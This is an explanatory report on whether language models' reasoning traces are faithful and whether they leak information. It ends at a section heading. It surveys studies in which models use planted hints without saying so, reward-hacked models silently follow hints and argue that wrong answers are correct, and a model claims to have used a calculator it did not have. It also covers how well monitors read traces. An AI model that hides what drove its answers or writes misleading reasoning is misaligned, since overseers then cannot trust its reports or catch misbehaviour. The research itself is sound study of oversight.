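# Reasoning traces of language models: are they faithful, and do they leak sensitive information?

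## What is a reasoning trace, and what would make it faithful?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought (CoT), before it gives its answer. For a math problem, the trace may contain a plan, some calculations, a false start and a check. For an assistant that sorts someone's email, it may contain notes on each message and what to do about it. According to OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Reasoning models*, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

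A trace looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers read traces to understand a model, and companies read them to catch misbehaviour, so it matters whether the text reflects what actually produced the answer. A trace may also leak information by repeating a diagnosis from the user's prompt, a passage from the training data, or instructions that the operator meant to keep hidden.

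### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time. Given the tokens so far, x₁ … xₜ, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the network again. Each run of the network is called a forward pass. The model produces its trace and its answer by this same procedure, and a marker in the text shows where the trace ends and the answer begins.

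*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) explains that a forward pass uses one kind of component to process information at each token's position and another, attention, to move information between positions. These components sit in a fixed number of layers, so a single pass allows only a fixed number of successive steps. Attention lets a later position use intermediate results from an earlier one, but only in layers above the one where the result arose. To bring a finished result back to the first layer, the model has to write it as a token.

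*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning as a search in which each step, like the decision to stop, depends on the result of the previous step. A network of fixed depth cannot carry out a search of arbitrary length in one pass, but it can take more steps by writing partial results as tokens and reading them back. The paper cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that an idealised transformer (the standard architecture for language models), allowed t(n) written steps on an input of length n, can simulate any Turing machine computation of t(n) steps. The proof shows what written steps make possible, but whether a model uses a given trace this way is an empirical question.

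The network therefore keeps no separate record of which words it wrote itself. Researchers can stop a model, edit its trace and start it again, and the model continues from the edited text as though it were its own, as the Canadian research institute Amii explains in *Unreliable narrators* (2026). Many experiments on faithfulness depend on this.

### What training rewards

In 2022 researchers found that they could prompt models to write intermediate steps, called chains of thought, and solve more problems. The prompts gave examples of worked solutions or just the phrase "Let's think step by step". Developers later created reasoning models by training models to write such steps with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned a reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, an early reasoning model. On AIME, a competition for strong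 American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

OpenAI gave few details of the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave many in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a first model, R1-Zero, its engineers took a base model, told it in a short template to put its reasoning between two tags and its answer after them, and set it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program scored every attempt on whether the answer was right and whether the tags were in place, with equal weight. The training algorithm then compared each attempt's reward rᵢ with the rest of its group:

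Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose all 16 attempts have the tags in place, four are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The right attempts each get A = 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew steadily longer, although no part of the reward was based on length, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more common in passages where the model went back over its work.

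The reward in this scheme depends on the answer and the tags, not on the content of the trace. Because A applies to a whole attempt, a useful calculation, a wrong turn and a decorative justification are all reinforced equally if they appear in the same successful attempt. A model that writes down what it computes earns the same reward as one that gets its answers some other way and writes a convincing derivation around them, if they are right equally often. In a 2025 post on its faithfulness research, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made the general point that there is no specific reason why a trace must reflect the true reasoning process.

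Training on correct answers helps in one way, by favouring traces that the model actually uses to reach its answer. When a problem is too hard for a single pass, the model has to put intermediate results where later passes can use them, and the trace is the obvious place. But this training gives the model no reason to mention a shortcut it took, and it doesn't require the useful tokens to mean anything to a reader. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, point to experiments in which meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, let models solve problems they had previously failed.

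DeepSeek added two rewards that applied to the trace when it trained its full model, R1. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its traces, so the engineers rewarded R1 for the share of the trace's words in the target language, although this slightly reduced performance. A later stage added a safety reward that covered the whole response, including the trace, while the helpfulness reward covered only the final part. These rewards favour text that is easier to read or that a safety classifier finds harmless, but neither measures whether the trace matches the model's computation. OpenAI had argued in 2024 that a developer who wants to monitor a trace cannot train policy compliance or user preferences onto it, because the model must be free to express its thoughts unaltered.

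### The computation and the text

Researchers can partly observe the computation itself. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a more readable approximation of Claude 3.5 Haiku and used it to trace which internal features (patterns of activity that often correspond to a concept) led to a given output. They then suppressed those features in the real model to see whether the output changed as predicted. In one example, the model reasoned in two steps without writing either down. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it formed an internal representation of Texas and used it to produce "Austin". When the researchers swapped that representation for California's, the model produced "Sacramento".

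Models can add numbers in a very different way from the one people learn at school. For 36 + 59, the same researchers found two parallel pathways. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. Asked afterwards how it had got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Because this explanation came after the answer, it is not strictly a reasoning trace, though writers on the subject often treat it as one. It does show that a model can learn to calculate and to describe calculation as two unrelated skills. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found an even stranger method in three mid-sized models, which represented numbers as points on a helix and, they propose, added by manipulating the helices.

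Barez and colleagues argue that some gap between a model's written reasoning and its computation is unavoidable, because a transformer computes along many routes at once while prose presents one step after another. Faced with 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the fact, place it in the multiplication table for 8 and compute the division, all in the same pass, but a written derivation presents only one of these. The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from small models, and a trace can omit detail without misrepresenting how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues also found a trace that matched the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had worked out the square root of 0.64 by taking the square root of 64, and its internal features showed that it had. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it could not compute directly, the model wrote that it had used a calculator.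 It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of any real calculation.

The researchers picked these case studies because the method worked on them, and they estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The case studies therefore show that one model can write both faithful and unfaithful traces, but not how often it does either.

### Faithfulness and the properties near it

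Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer. In the most demanding version, Barez and colleagues treat a trace as an explanation and count it as faithful if it gives a correct, simplified causal model of the computation. The trace may leave out detail, but it has to identify the factors that mattered and how they interacted. They break this into four criteria.

- Causal relevance: each written step matters, so that replacing it with its negation would change the answer.
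- Causal dependence: the conclusion comes from the written reasoning, and not from some other factor that the reasoning dresses up.
- Completeness: the trace discloses every critical cause.
- Soundness: the steps follow correct standards of reasoning.

The last criterion, soundness, doesn't fit well with the others. A model can reason badly, and someone looking for the error needs an accurate record of that bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not a strict requirement, yet they also call the four criteria jointly necessary. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from whether the steps are correct, which they call *validity*, and this usage is clearer.

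*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, which applies to a single reasoning step. A step is faithful if the model's internal activity encodes the step's content and that encoding helps cause the output. A trace made entirely of such steps could still leave out the factor that decided the output, so it would meet this definition but fail the completeness criterion. When two papers seem to disagree about how faithful traces are, they may be using different definitions.

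People often confuse four other properties with faithfulness. A trace is *plausible* if it reads well. It *verbalises* a factor that influenced the answer if it explicitly mentions that factor. Reasoning is *load-bearing* if the answer depends on the written steps, so that changing them changes the answer. *Monitorability* is how well an observer can tell what the model is doing from the trace or other available evidence.

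A reasoning trace can differ from how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues imagine a prompt that asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, but also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" (the correct total is 30 cm). Suppose the model copies the total from the prompt, but writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 and the perimeter is therefore 5 + 12 + 13 = 32 cm. The trace would be unfaithful because it presents the copied total as the result of a calculation.

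The trace is plausible because it is laid out like a textbook solution and uses the right theorem. Only a reader who redoes the last sum will notice that the total should be 30, not 32. The trace fails on verbalisation because it never mentions the line in the prompt. The work on the third side is not load-bearing, because changing the 13 to a 14 would still leave the answer at 32. Monitorability depends on who is checking the trace and what they are looking for. Someone looking for wrong answers can catch this one by adding three numbers. The trace alone gives no sign of whether something in the prompt swayed the model, but a checker who also has the prompt could match the two lines in seconds.

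Suppose the model writes the same derivation without the false line and with the correct total of 30. A model that had memorised this very common triangle, including its perimeter, might write exactly the same words as one that worked out the total. Only the second model's trace would be faithful, and a reader could not tell the two apart from the text. Li and colleagues describe faithfulness as a relation between trace and computation, not a property of the trace alone. Testing it requires intervening on the input, the written steps or the network's internal activity.

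In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) used a classifier to look for contradictions between consecutive sentences in the traces of seven models on four benchmarks. Coherence by this measure had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy. The study did not test faithfulness, and contradiction detection is a crude measure of writing quality, but the result is a reason to be wary of trusting an answer because its reasoning is coherent.

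Monitorability can fail even when the observer has all the relevant information. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code that another model had inspected for security flaws, that model's trace and final answer, and the reference answer. The jury graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. For the main model tested, it matched the human grade 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common grade would have matched 53% of the time. Across three models, the jury marked as incorrect only 4 of the 34 analyses that humans had marked incorrect. One of the analyses it missed relied on a buffer overflow that could not happen. The jury's errors are not evidence that the traces were unfaithful. When the researchers suppressed an internal direction linked to spotting a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11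 for random directions. That difference is borderline significant (p = 0.051), which makes it less firm than the jury result and only weak evidence that the traces are faithful. Li and colleagues do not claim that they are.

Barez and colleagues accept that an unfaithful trace can still be useful to a monitor, as long as some of the incriminating information appears in the text. A monitor looking for sabotage needs the trace to include something about the sabotage, but not a full explanation of why the model chose one variable name over another.

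Researchers confuse these ideas often enough for it to matter. Barez and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods. They estimated that 21.7% of the papers proposed a method or made a safety argument that relied on the trace being a true account of the model's computation. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did. But in 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models on questions that contained hints about the answer, and when the models used a hint, one mentioned it 25% of the time and the other 39%.

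### Who sees which version

So far "the trace" has meant the *raw trace*, the text as the model generated it. Most people who use a commercial reasoning model never see the raw trace, only the *final answer* and perhaps a *trace summary*, a shortened rewrite. A customer, in this report, is a business whose software calls the model over the internet and passes the answers on to its own users. Customers may also receive an *encrypted trace*, a block of unreadable data that their software stores and sends back on the next turn so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning.

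| Form | What it contains | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Every token the model wrote before its answer | The company that runs the model; for a model with downloadable weights, anyone who runs it |
| Trace summary | A shortened rewrite, sometimes with material removed | Users of chat products; customers who ask for it |
| Encrypted trace | The reasoning in a form only the provider can read | Customers' software, which stores it and returns it |
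| Final answer | The text after the trace | Everyone |

When OpenAI launched o1, it hid the raw trace and showed a model-written summary. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep the trace usable for monitoring, and it acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. Its guide for the GPT-5.5 generation still keeps the raw trace hidden. Customers pay for the reasoning tokens and can see how many there were, but they get a summary only if they request one. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models return summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Anthropic's documentation now states that the visible text is never the raw chain of thought, and one setting leaves out even the summary.

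Models with downloadable weights are the exception. DeepSeek released R1's weights, so anyone who runs the model can read the raw trace. OpenAI did the same with its gpt-oss models, but its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) tells developers not to show the raw trace to end users. It recommends showing them a summary written by a second model, which also blocks harmful content.

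A summary can mislead its reader if the raw trace misrepresents the computation or if the summary misrepresents the raw trace. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a monitor would use to judge confidence, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not test this. Nearly all the research on faithfulness concerns raw traces, so its results may not apply to the summaries that most people read.

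### What a trace can expose

The same mechanism explains why traces leak. The network computes each token from all the text in its context and from its weights, and information from either can appear in the trace. The context includes the user's prompt, any documents or messages the model has fetched, and usually operator instructions that the user cannot see. One reason OpenAI gives for keeping the raw gpt-oss trace from end users is that it could reveal rules from those instructions. The weights hold facts and sometimes whole passages from the training data, which may include personal details or material that a developer has since tried to remove.

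A leak often occurs when a trace verbalises sensitive information and the wrong person reads it. Suppose a clinic's assistant recommends against a drug because the patient's notes mention HIV treatment. To give the real reason, the trace has to mention the treatment, or at least hint at it. Leaving it out protects the patient's privacy but misinforms anyone checking the recommendation.

Removing sensitive information does not always make a trace less faithful. A model may copy the patient's address into its trace while working out a dose, even though the address has no effect on the result. Deleting the address would leave the trace just as faithful. The trade-off between faithfulness and privacy therefore depends largely on how many leaks are of this kind, and also on who receives which version of the trace. A patient who reads her own diagnosis in a summary learns nothing new, but the same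 sentence in the raw trace may be stored in a log that the clinic's software supplier can search.

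## Do models mention what influenced their answers?

Researchers can't list everything that influenced a model's answer, but they can add one influence, such as a hint, and check whether the trace mentions it. This hint test measures only verbalisation, and researchers disagree about how much they can infer about faithfulness in general from a low score.

### The hint test

A typical hint test has four steps.

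1. Ask the model a question, usually multiple-choice, and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D".
3. Keep only the cases where the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the trace in each of those cases mentions the hint.

The score is the share of the kept cases in which the trace mentions the hint. Step 3 matters because if the hint didn't affect the answer, there is no influence for the trace to mention.

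A model's answer can change after a hint is added even if the hint had no influence, because models don't always answer the same question the same way and small changes in wording can affect their answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that this noise changed answers about 1% to 5% of the time. The hints they studied changed reasoning models' answers about 10% to 30% of the time, so noise could explain a noticeable part of the hints' apparent influence.

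Researchers can estimate this noise from the answers that move to an option the hint did not suggest. Take 100 questions with four options each. After the hint, 40 answers move to the hinted option and 10 move to the two other options. The hint gave the model no reason to pick either of those two, so noise accounts for about 5 moves per option. If noise also sent 5 answers to the hinted option, the hint itself changed only 35. Suppose 14 traces mention the hint. The corrected rate is then 14 of 35, or 40%, where the uncorrected rate would be 14 of 40, or 35%. In general:

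corrected rate = m / (h − o / (k − 2))

Here m is the number of traces that mention the hint, h the number of answers that moved to the hinted option, o the number that moved to other options, and k the number of options per question. The formula subtracts 2 from k to exclude the original answer and the hinted one.

The correction assumes that noise spreads evenly over the options and that no trace mentioned the hint when the answer changed by chance. Both assumptions are rough. On a hard question, a model is often far more likely to pick one wrong option than the others. *CRoS* (2026) reduces the problem by using open-ended questions that the model first answers correctly, and then hinting at a wrong answer. Without a list of options, a model is unlikely to guess that particular wrong answer by chance.

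### How often reasoning models mention a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, before reasoning models existed. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin's team added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, or worked examples whose correct answers followed a pattern. These features swayed the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the models did not mention them in their step-by-step explanations.

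Reasoning models mention what influenced their answers more often than ordinary models do. Chua and Evans tested seven kinds of cue on three reasoning models and on ordinary models asked to think step by step. When a Stanford professor's opinion changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. The reasoning models from Google and Qwen did so 68% and 47% of the time, and the best ordinary model did so 13% of the time.

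The rates fell for less explicit cues. In one version, a black square marked the right answer in a series of easy examples and then appeared beside an option in the real question. The three reasoning models mentioned the square between 17% and 35% of the time, compared with 3% for the best ordinary model. When a model changed its answer after a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", it almost never mentioned the reply as the reason in its trace.

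A model that writes long traces might mention a cue only because it mentions everything in its prompt. Chua and Evans therefore also calculated a score that penalises a model for crediting cues that had not changed its answer, and the reasoning models still scored higher.

Anthropic's lower rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for R1, are averages over a wider mix of hints. Some hints were neutral, such as a professor's opinion. Others were more troubling, such as a message that told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave it the answer, and left it to decide whether to use the information. For this kind of hint, Claude's traces mentioned the source 41% of the time and R1's 19%. The traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

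Anthropic's researchers then tried to raise the rate through training. They expected that a model trained on hard maths and coding problems would rely more on its trace and therefore mention hints more often. The rate rose at first, by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, but it levelled off at 28% and 20%, even with much more training.

In another experiment, they rewarded models for giving the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. This imitated *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward through a loophole instead of doing the task as intended. The models learned to use the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, and their traces often argued that the wrong answer was correct. This is roughly what one would expect when the reward depends only on the answer.

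A reward that does depend on the reasoning can make models less likely to mention what influenced them. Developers often trained ordinary models with a *reward model*, a second network that scores the whole response, including the reasoning. Chua and Evans suspected that such a network would give a higher score to a response that simply argued for its answer than to one that admitted deferring to a professor. They had no access to the developers' reward models, so they prompted GPT-4o to score responses instead. It gave higher scores to the responses that left the cue out. This evidence is indirect, as they acknowledge, but it offers a plausible explanation for the gap between R1 and DeepSeek-V3.

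### Which hints go unmentioned

Young ran the test on a much larger scale, using 12 reasoning models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. All the models have public weights or expose their traces. In 10,276 cases, a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer to the wrong option named in the hint. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate, 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest, 89.9%. Model size explained very little of the difference.

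The kind of hint mattered more. Models were least likely to acknowledge a message claiming they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation (35.5%), followed by a professor's opinion (53.9%). They were most likely to acknowledge hints that involved breaking rules, such as an answer taken from a stolen key (79.4%). Young suggests that models have more difficulty reporting that they deferred to social pressure, and that safety training may encourage them to flag rule-breaking.

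Anthropic's results don't fit this pattern well. R1 mentioned the unauthorised-access hints less often than hints in general. The wording may be responsible, because Young explicitly told the model to use the stolen information, while Anthropic left the choice open. If so, small differences in a hint's wording can reverse the order of the categories.

Whether a hint is helpful or harmful can greatly affect how often a model mentions it. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful hints. It may mention harmful hints more often because they conflict with its own working and so give it something to discuss. Helpful hints still had an effect, since R1 rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had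 one. When R1 didn't mention the hint, a reader of the trace would see a more confident derivation but not the reason for the confidence.

These rates are all for traces. Final answers mention the influence much less often, according to a rougher count in which Young searched traces and answers for words such as "professor" and "grader". Averaged over the 12 models, such words appeared in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, they appeared in 93% of traces and 0% of answers.

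Young describes this as models suppressing what they recognise internally, which seems too strong. A final answer is usually a short statement of the result and leaves out most of the working, embarrassing or not. Still, someone who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint, even when the trace discusses it openly.

### What counts as a mention

Young's rate for R1, 74.8%, is almost twice the 39% that Anthropic found. Young gives three likely reasons: the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the two studies, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

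The grading method can change a score considerably. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young graded the same 10,276 traces in three ways. A search for telltale phrases counted 74.4% of them as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the traces where the search found nothing raised the rate to 82.6%. For the third method, Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint was a *reason* for the answer, which produced the 69.7% given above. The 74.4% figure is somewhat doubtful, because the paper's own breakdown by type of hint implies about 82% for the phrase search alone.

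The gap between the other two methods depends heavily on the hint.

| Hint | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| An answer from a stolen key | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |

Of the 2,034 traces with a professor hint, 883 passed the phrase search but failed the judge's check for dependence, while only 2 did the reverse. A trace might, for example, mention the professor's opinion, then derive option D from first principles without mentioning the professor again. The phrase search would count the mention, but the judge may decide that the trace presents the derivation, not the professor, as the reason for the answer.

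Either standard can be appropriate, depending on how the trace is used. A bare mention of the hint may be enough to warn a monitor about outside influence, but someone who treats the trace as an explanation needs to know what the hint did. The two standards also rank the models differently. Of the 12 models, Qwen3.5-27B came first by the search-and-panel method but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's judgement, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable across the two methods, which seems inconsistent with these results.

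Other studies use different criteria for what counts as mentioning a cue. Chua and Evans told their judge to count a trace only if it suggested that the model would have chosen differently without the cue. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) has its judge answer "not verbalized" whenever it is uncertain, which lowers scores. Comparing percentages across these papers is therefore risky, even for the same model.

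The score is also a fraction, and it can improve without the model becoming more open, because it rises not only when more traces mention the hint but also when fewer unmentioned hints change the answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that a wrapper around a model can reach a perfect score. The proof assumes that the model is deterministic, that some hints still change its answers, and that a second model always correctly identifies whether an explanation credits the hint. Such a wrapper could be useful, but its score would describe the whole system, not how readily the model itself reports influences.

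### Omission or concealment

A model whose trace doesn't mention a hint may be concealing it or may simply have left it out. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tried to distinguish the two by giving 11 models questions with misleading hints, then asking whether they had noticed any hints and whether these had influenced their reasoning. The models mentioned the hint unprompted in 20.7% of trials, but when asked afterwards, they confirmed noticing it in 99.4%. Mehta concludes that models see the hints and choose not to report them.

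The experiment can't show this because the 20.7% covers every trial, including those where the model ignored the hint. In one example, the question asked what GDP means, and a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified answer. The model answered "Gross Domestic Product" without mentioning the tag. The tag had not changed its answer, so the explanation left out nothing that mattered.

The follow-up question was also leading. The hint was still in the conversation, so a model could find it when asked, even if it hadn't influenced the first answer. Mehta acknowledges that the question may have inflated the rate. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. One table lists 317 trials in which a model followed a hint silently and then denied it, but the reported confirmation rates allow for only about 33 denials. The table may count denials of influence while the rates count denials of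 having noticed the hint, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Telling models to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100% in the main experiment. But when Mehta gave the same instruction with questions that contained no hint, 68.2% of responses still counted as reports. Some of these may be scoring errors, because the software searched for words such as "hint" and "notice" and would have counted "I notice no hints" as a report. In a separate comparison, models given the instruction were also less accurate (27.7%, against 43.6% without it) and followed the misleading hint more often (53.2% of trials, against 29.5%).

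In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) agree with Barez and colleagues that prose can't capture the whole computation, but they conclude that a trace that omits the hint may be merely incomplete and still correctly describe the parts it covers. They also found that some traces that omitted the hint did influence the answer, because replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed the answer.

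To test their view, they drew 128 responses to each question from three small models and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. They reasoned that if a model tends to leave the hint out for lack of space, the hint should appear in some of the other samples. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance rose steeply for Google's Gemma 3 4B, to nearly 90% with 16 traces, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. For hints in metadata or marked with black squares, extra samples made almost no difference.

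This shows that a model can mention the professor, but a monitor normally has only one trace. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. A model can therefore score high over many samples and still leave out the hint in most of them. The flat results for metadata and black squares are harder to explain by a shortage of space, and Zaman and Srivastava treat them as a different phenomenon.

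Some traces omit the real reason for an answer and give a false fact in its place. Chua and Evans give the example of a question about which culture people once called the temple-mound builders. Without a hint, the model correctly answered "Mississippian". With a hint that a professor had supposedly chosen "Hohokam", the model gave that answer in one response and justified it with the false claim that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders.

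Another objection, which Anthropic raises about its own study, is that the questions are too easy to require written reasoning. If a model can answer without its trace, the trace can contain anything, but on a harder task the model might have to write down what it is really doing. The study also found that models mentioned hints less often on more difficult questions, but this does not settle the objection, because a hint can make a difficult question easy. A model that may need pages to work out a graduate-level physics problem can copy the letter C from the prompt with hardly any computation. The test therefore reveals little about influences that a model can use only by reasoning about them at length.

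Evidence from inside the network could help settle what it means when a trace doesn't mention a hint. Li and colleagues looked for the mechanism by which a hint from an authority changed a model's answers to factual questions, but seven analyses failed to isolate a compact mechanism. It may be spread widely through the network, or the methods may have missed it, so the result isn't evidence for or against the faithfulness of the traces. For now, the test can show that a hint changed an answer and that the trace did not mention it, but usually not how the hint changed the answer.

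### Cues that arrive through tools

Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, but an assistant that searches someone's email or reads documents gets much of its information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this difference affects whether models mention the hint. Its evaluation, FACE-Eval, contains 5,000 prompts on questions without a single correct answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt includes a cue to the user's preferences, such as a sign that the user is politically liberal or conservative.

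The researchers varied where the cue appeared and how directly it revealed the preference. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, with the same wording in both. It was either a direct summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. A trace passed only if the model stated a decision to tailor its answer to the preference, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the cue.

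All 15 open-weight models stated this decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from a user message. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference. Averaged over summaries and raw material, the drop from user messages to tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

A low rate of disclosure matters less if the model rarely follows the cue. Gema and colleagues therefore also report *unverbalised adoption*, the share of all the answers they analysed that follow the preference without a stated decision to do so:

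unverbalised adoption = f × (1 − v)

Unverbalised adoption is f × (1 − v), where f is the share of answers that follow the cue and v is the share of those answers whose traces include the decision to follow it. If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of their traces include that decision, unverbalised adoption is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. OLMo's unverbalised adoption of cues from tools stayed low because its answers seldom followed them, even though its traces contained little about them. In every model, unverbalised adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools than for cues from user messages.

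Part of this gap could be due to chance. The preferences come in opposing pairs, so an answer that leans one way for unrelated reasons will match the cued side in some prompts. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by excluding scenarios in which the model took a firm position without any cue, but they don't subtract the matches that would have happened anyway, as the correction for multiple-choice tests does. If tool results influence models less, a larger share of the apparent cue-following in those conditions would be coincidence, and in those cases there would be no influence for the trace to mention.

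Still, the gap appeared in all 15 models, and the main findings held with a second judge from a different company. Disclosure rates were higher with that judge for every model, so the comparison between tools and users is more reliable than any single percentage.

Instructions did not reliably close the gap in unverbalised adoption. Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of each piece of relevant information and explain how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On several of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues from users. Telling the models that a system would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 percentage points. A similar notice also had little effect in Mehta's study, where models mentioned 21.8% of hints with the notice and 20.7% without it.

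### Unfaithful traces without planted hints

All these experiments rely on an influence that a researcher added. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary questions. They asked models to compare two things, such as the locations of two places or the release dates of two films, and then asked the same question with the two swapped. The answers to "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" can't both be "no" unless X and Y are at the same latitude, and the researchers filtered out ambiguous pairs.

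Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The reasoning in one trace was that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern hemisphere. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, the model should have answered "yes" on the same grounds, but it answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. The argument in one of those traces was that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents. Each argument looks passable alone, but together they suggest that something other than the stated argument decided the answer.

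A single contradiction could be a slip, so Arcuschin and colleagues set three conditions for counting a pair as unfaithful. The model's accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers across the group of questions containing the pair had to lean towards "yes" or "no". And the correct answer to the version it got wrong more often had to go against that lean. The Gemini example meets the first condition, with 99% accuracy on one version and at most 37% on the other.

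Across 4,834 pairs, GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithfulness, 13.5%. Reasoning models had far lower rates, with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. A larger budget slightly raised Claude's rate. With it, Claude sometimes gave made-up reasons for a "yes" or "no" where it had declined to answer for lack of information with the smaller budget.

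These percentages are much lower than the results of hint tests, but the two measure different things. A hint test's percentage is out of the cases where a known influence changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues' percentages are out of all the pairs, most of which probably involved no strong bias to disclose. Their method also finds only biases that produce contradictions, so it would miss an influence that pushed the model towards consistent answers. The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging about this particular failure, but they don't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet discloses 99.96% of what influences it.

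Arcuschin and colleagues also discuss a more innocent explanation for the contradictions, that changing the word order might change which facts the model recalls. If it recalls one release date for a film when asked one question and a different date when asked the other, each trace could accurately record reasoning from a faulty memory. But the researchers point out that the errors lean systematically towards one answer, and that the network's internal activity partly encodes the bias before the reasoning begins. They call this evidence preliminary. Bias explains the Gemini example better than it explains a changed release date, because in the Gemini example the model kept the same facts and changed the standard of argument.

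They also report a second kind of unfaithfulness, in which a model facing a hard maths problem jumps to the correct answer through an illogical step and presents the result as proved. When shown that step in a separate conversation, the model classified it as illogical. Whether this is unfaithful depends on the definition. If a faithful trace is one that shows how the model got its answer, then the trace is faithful when the model really used the bad step, even though the reasoning is invalid. It is unfaithful if the model guessed the answer first and wrote the step to connect the problem to the guess.

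## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

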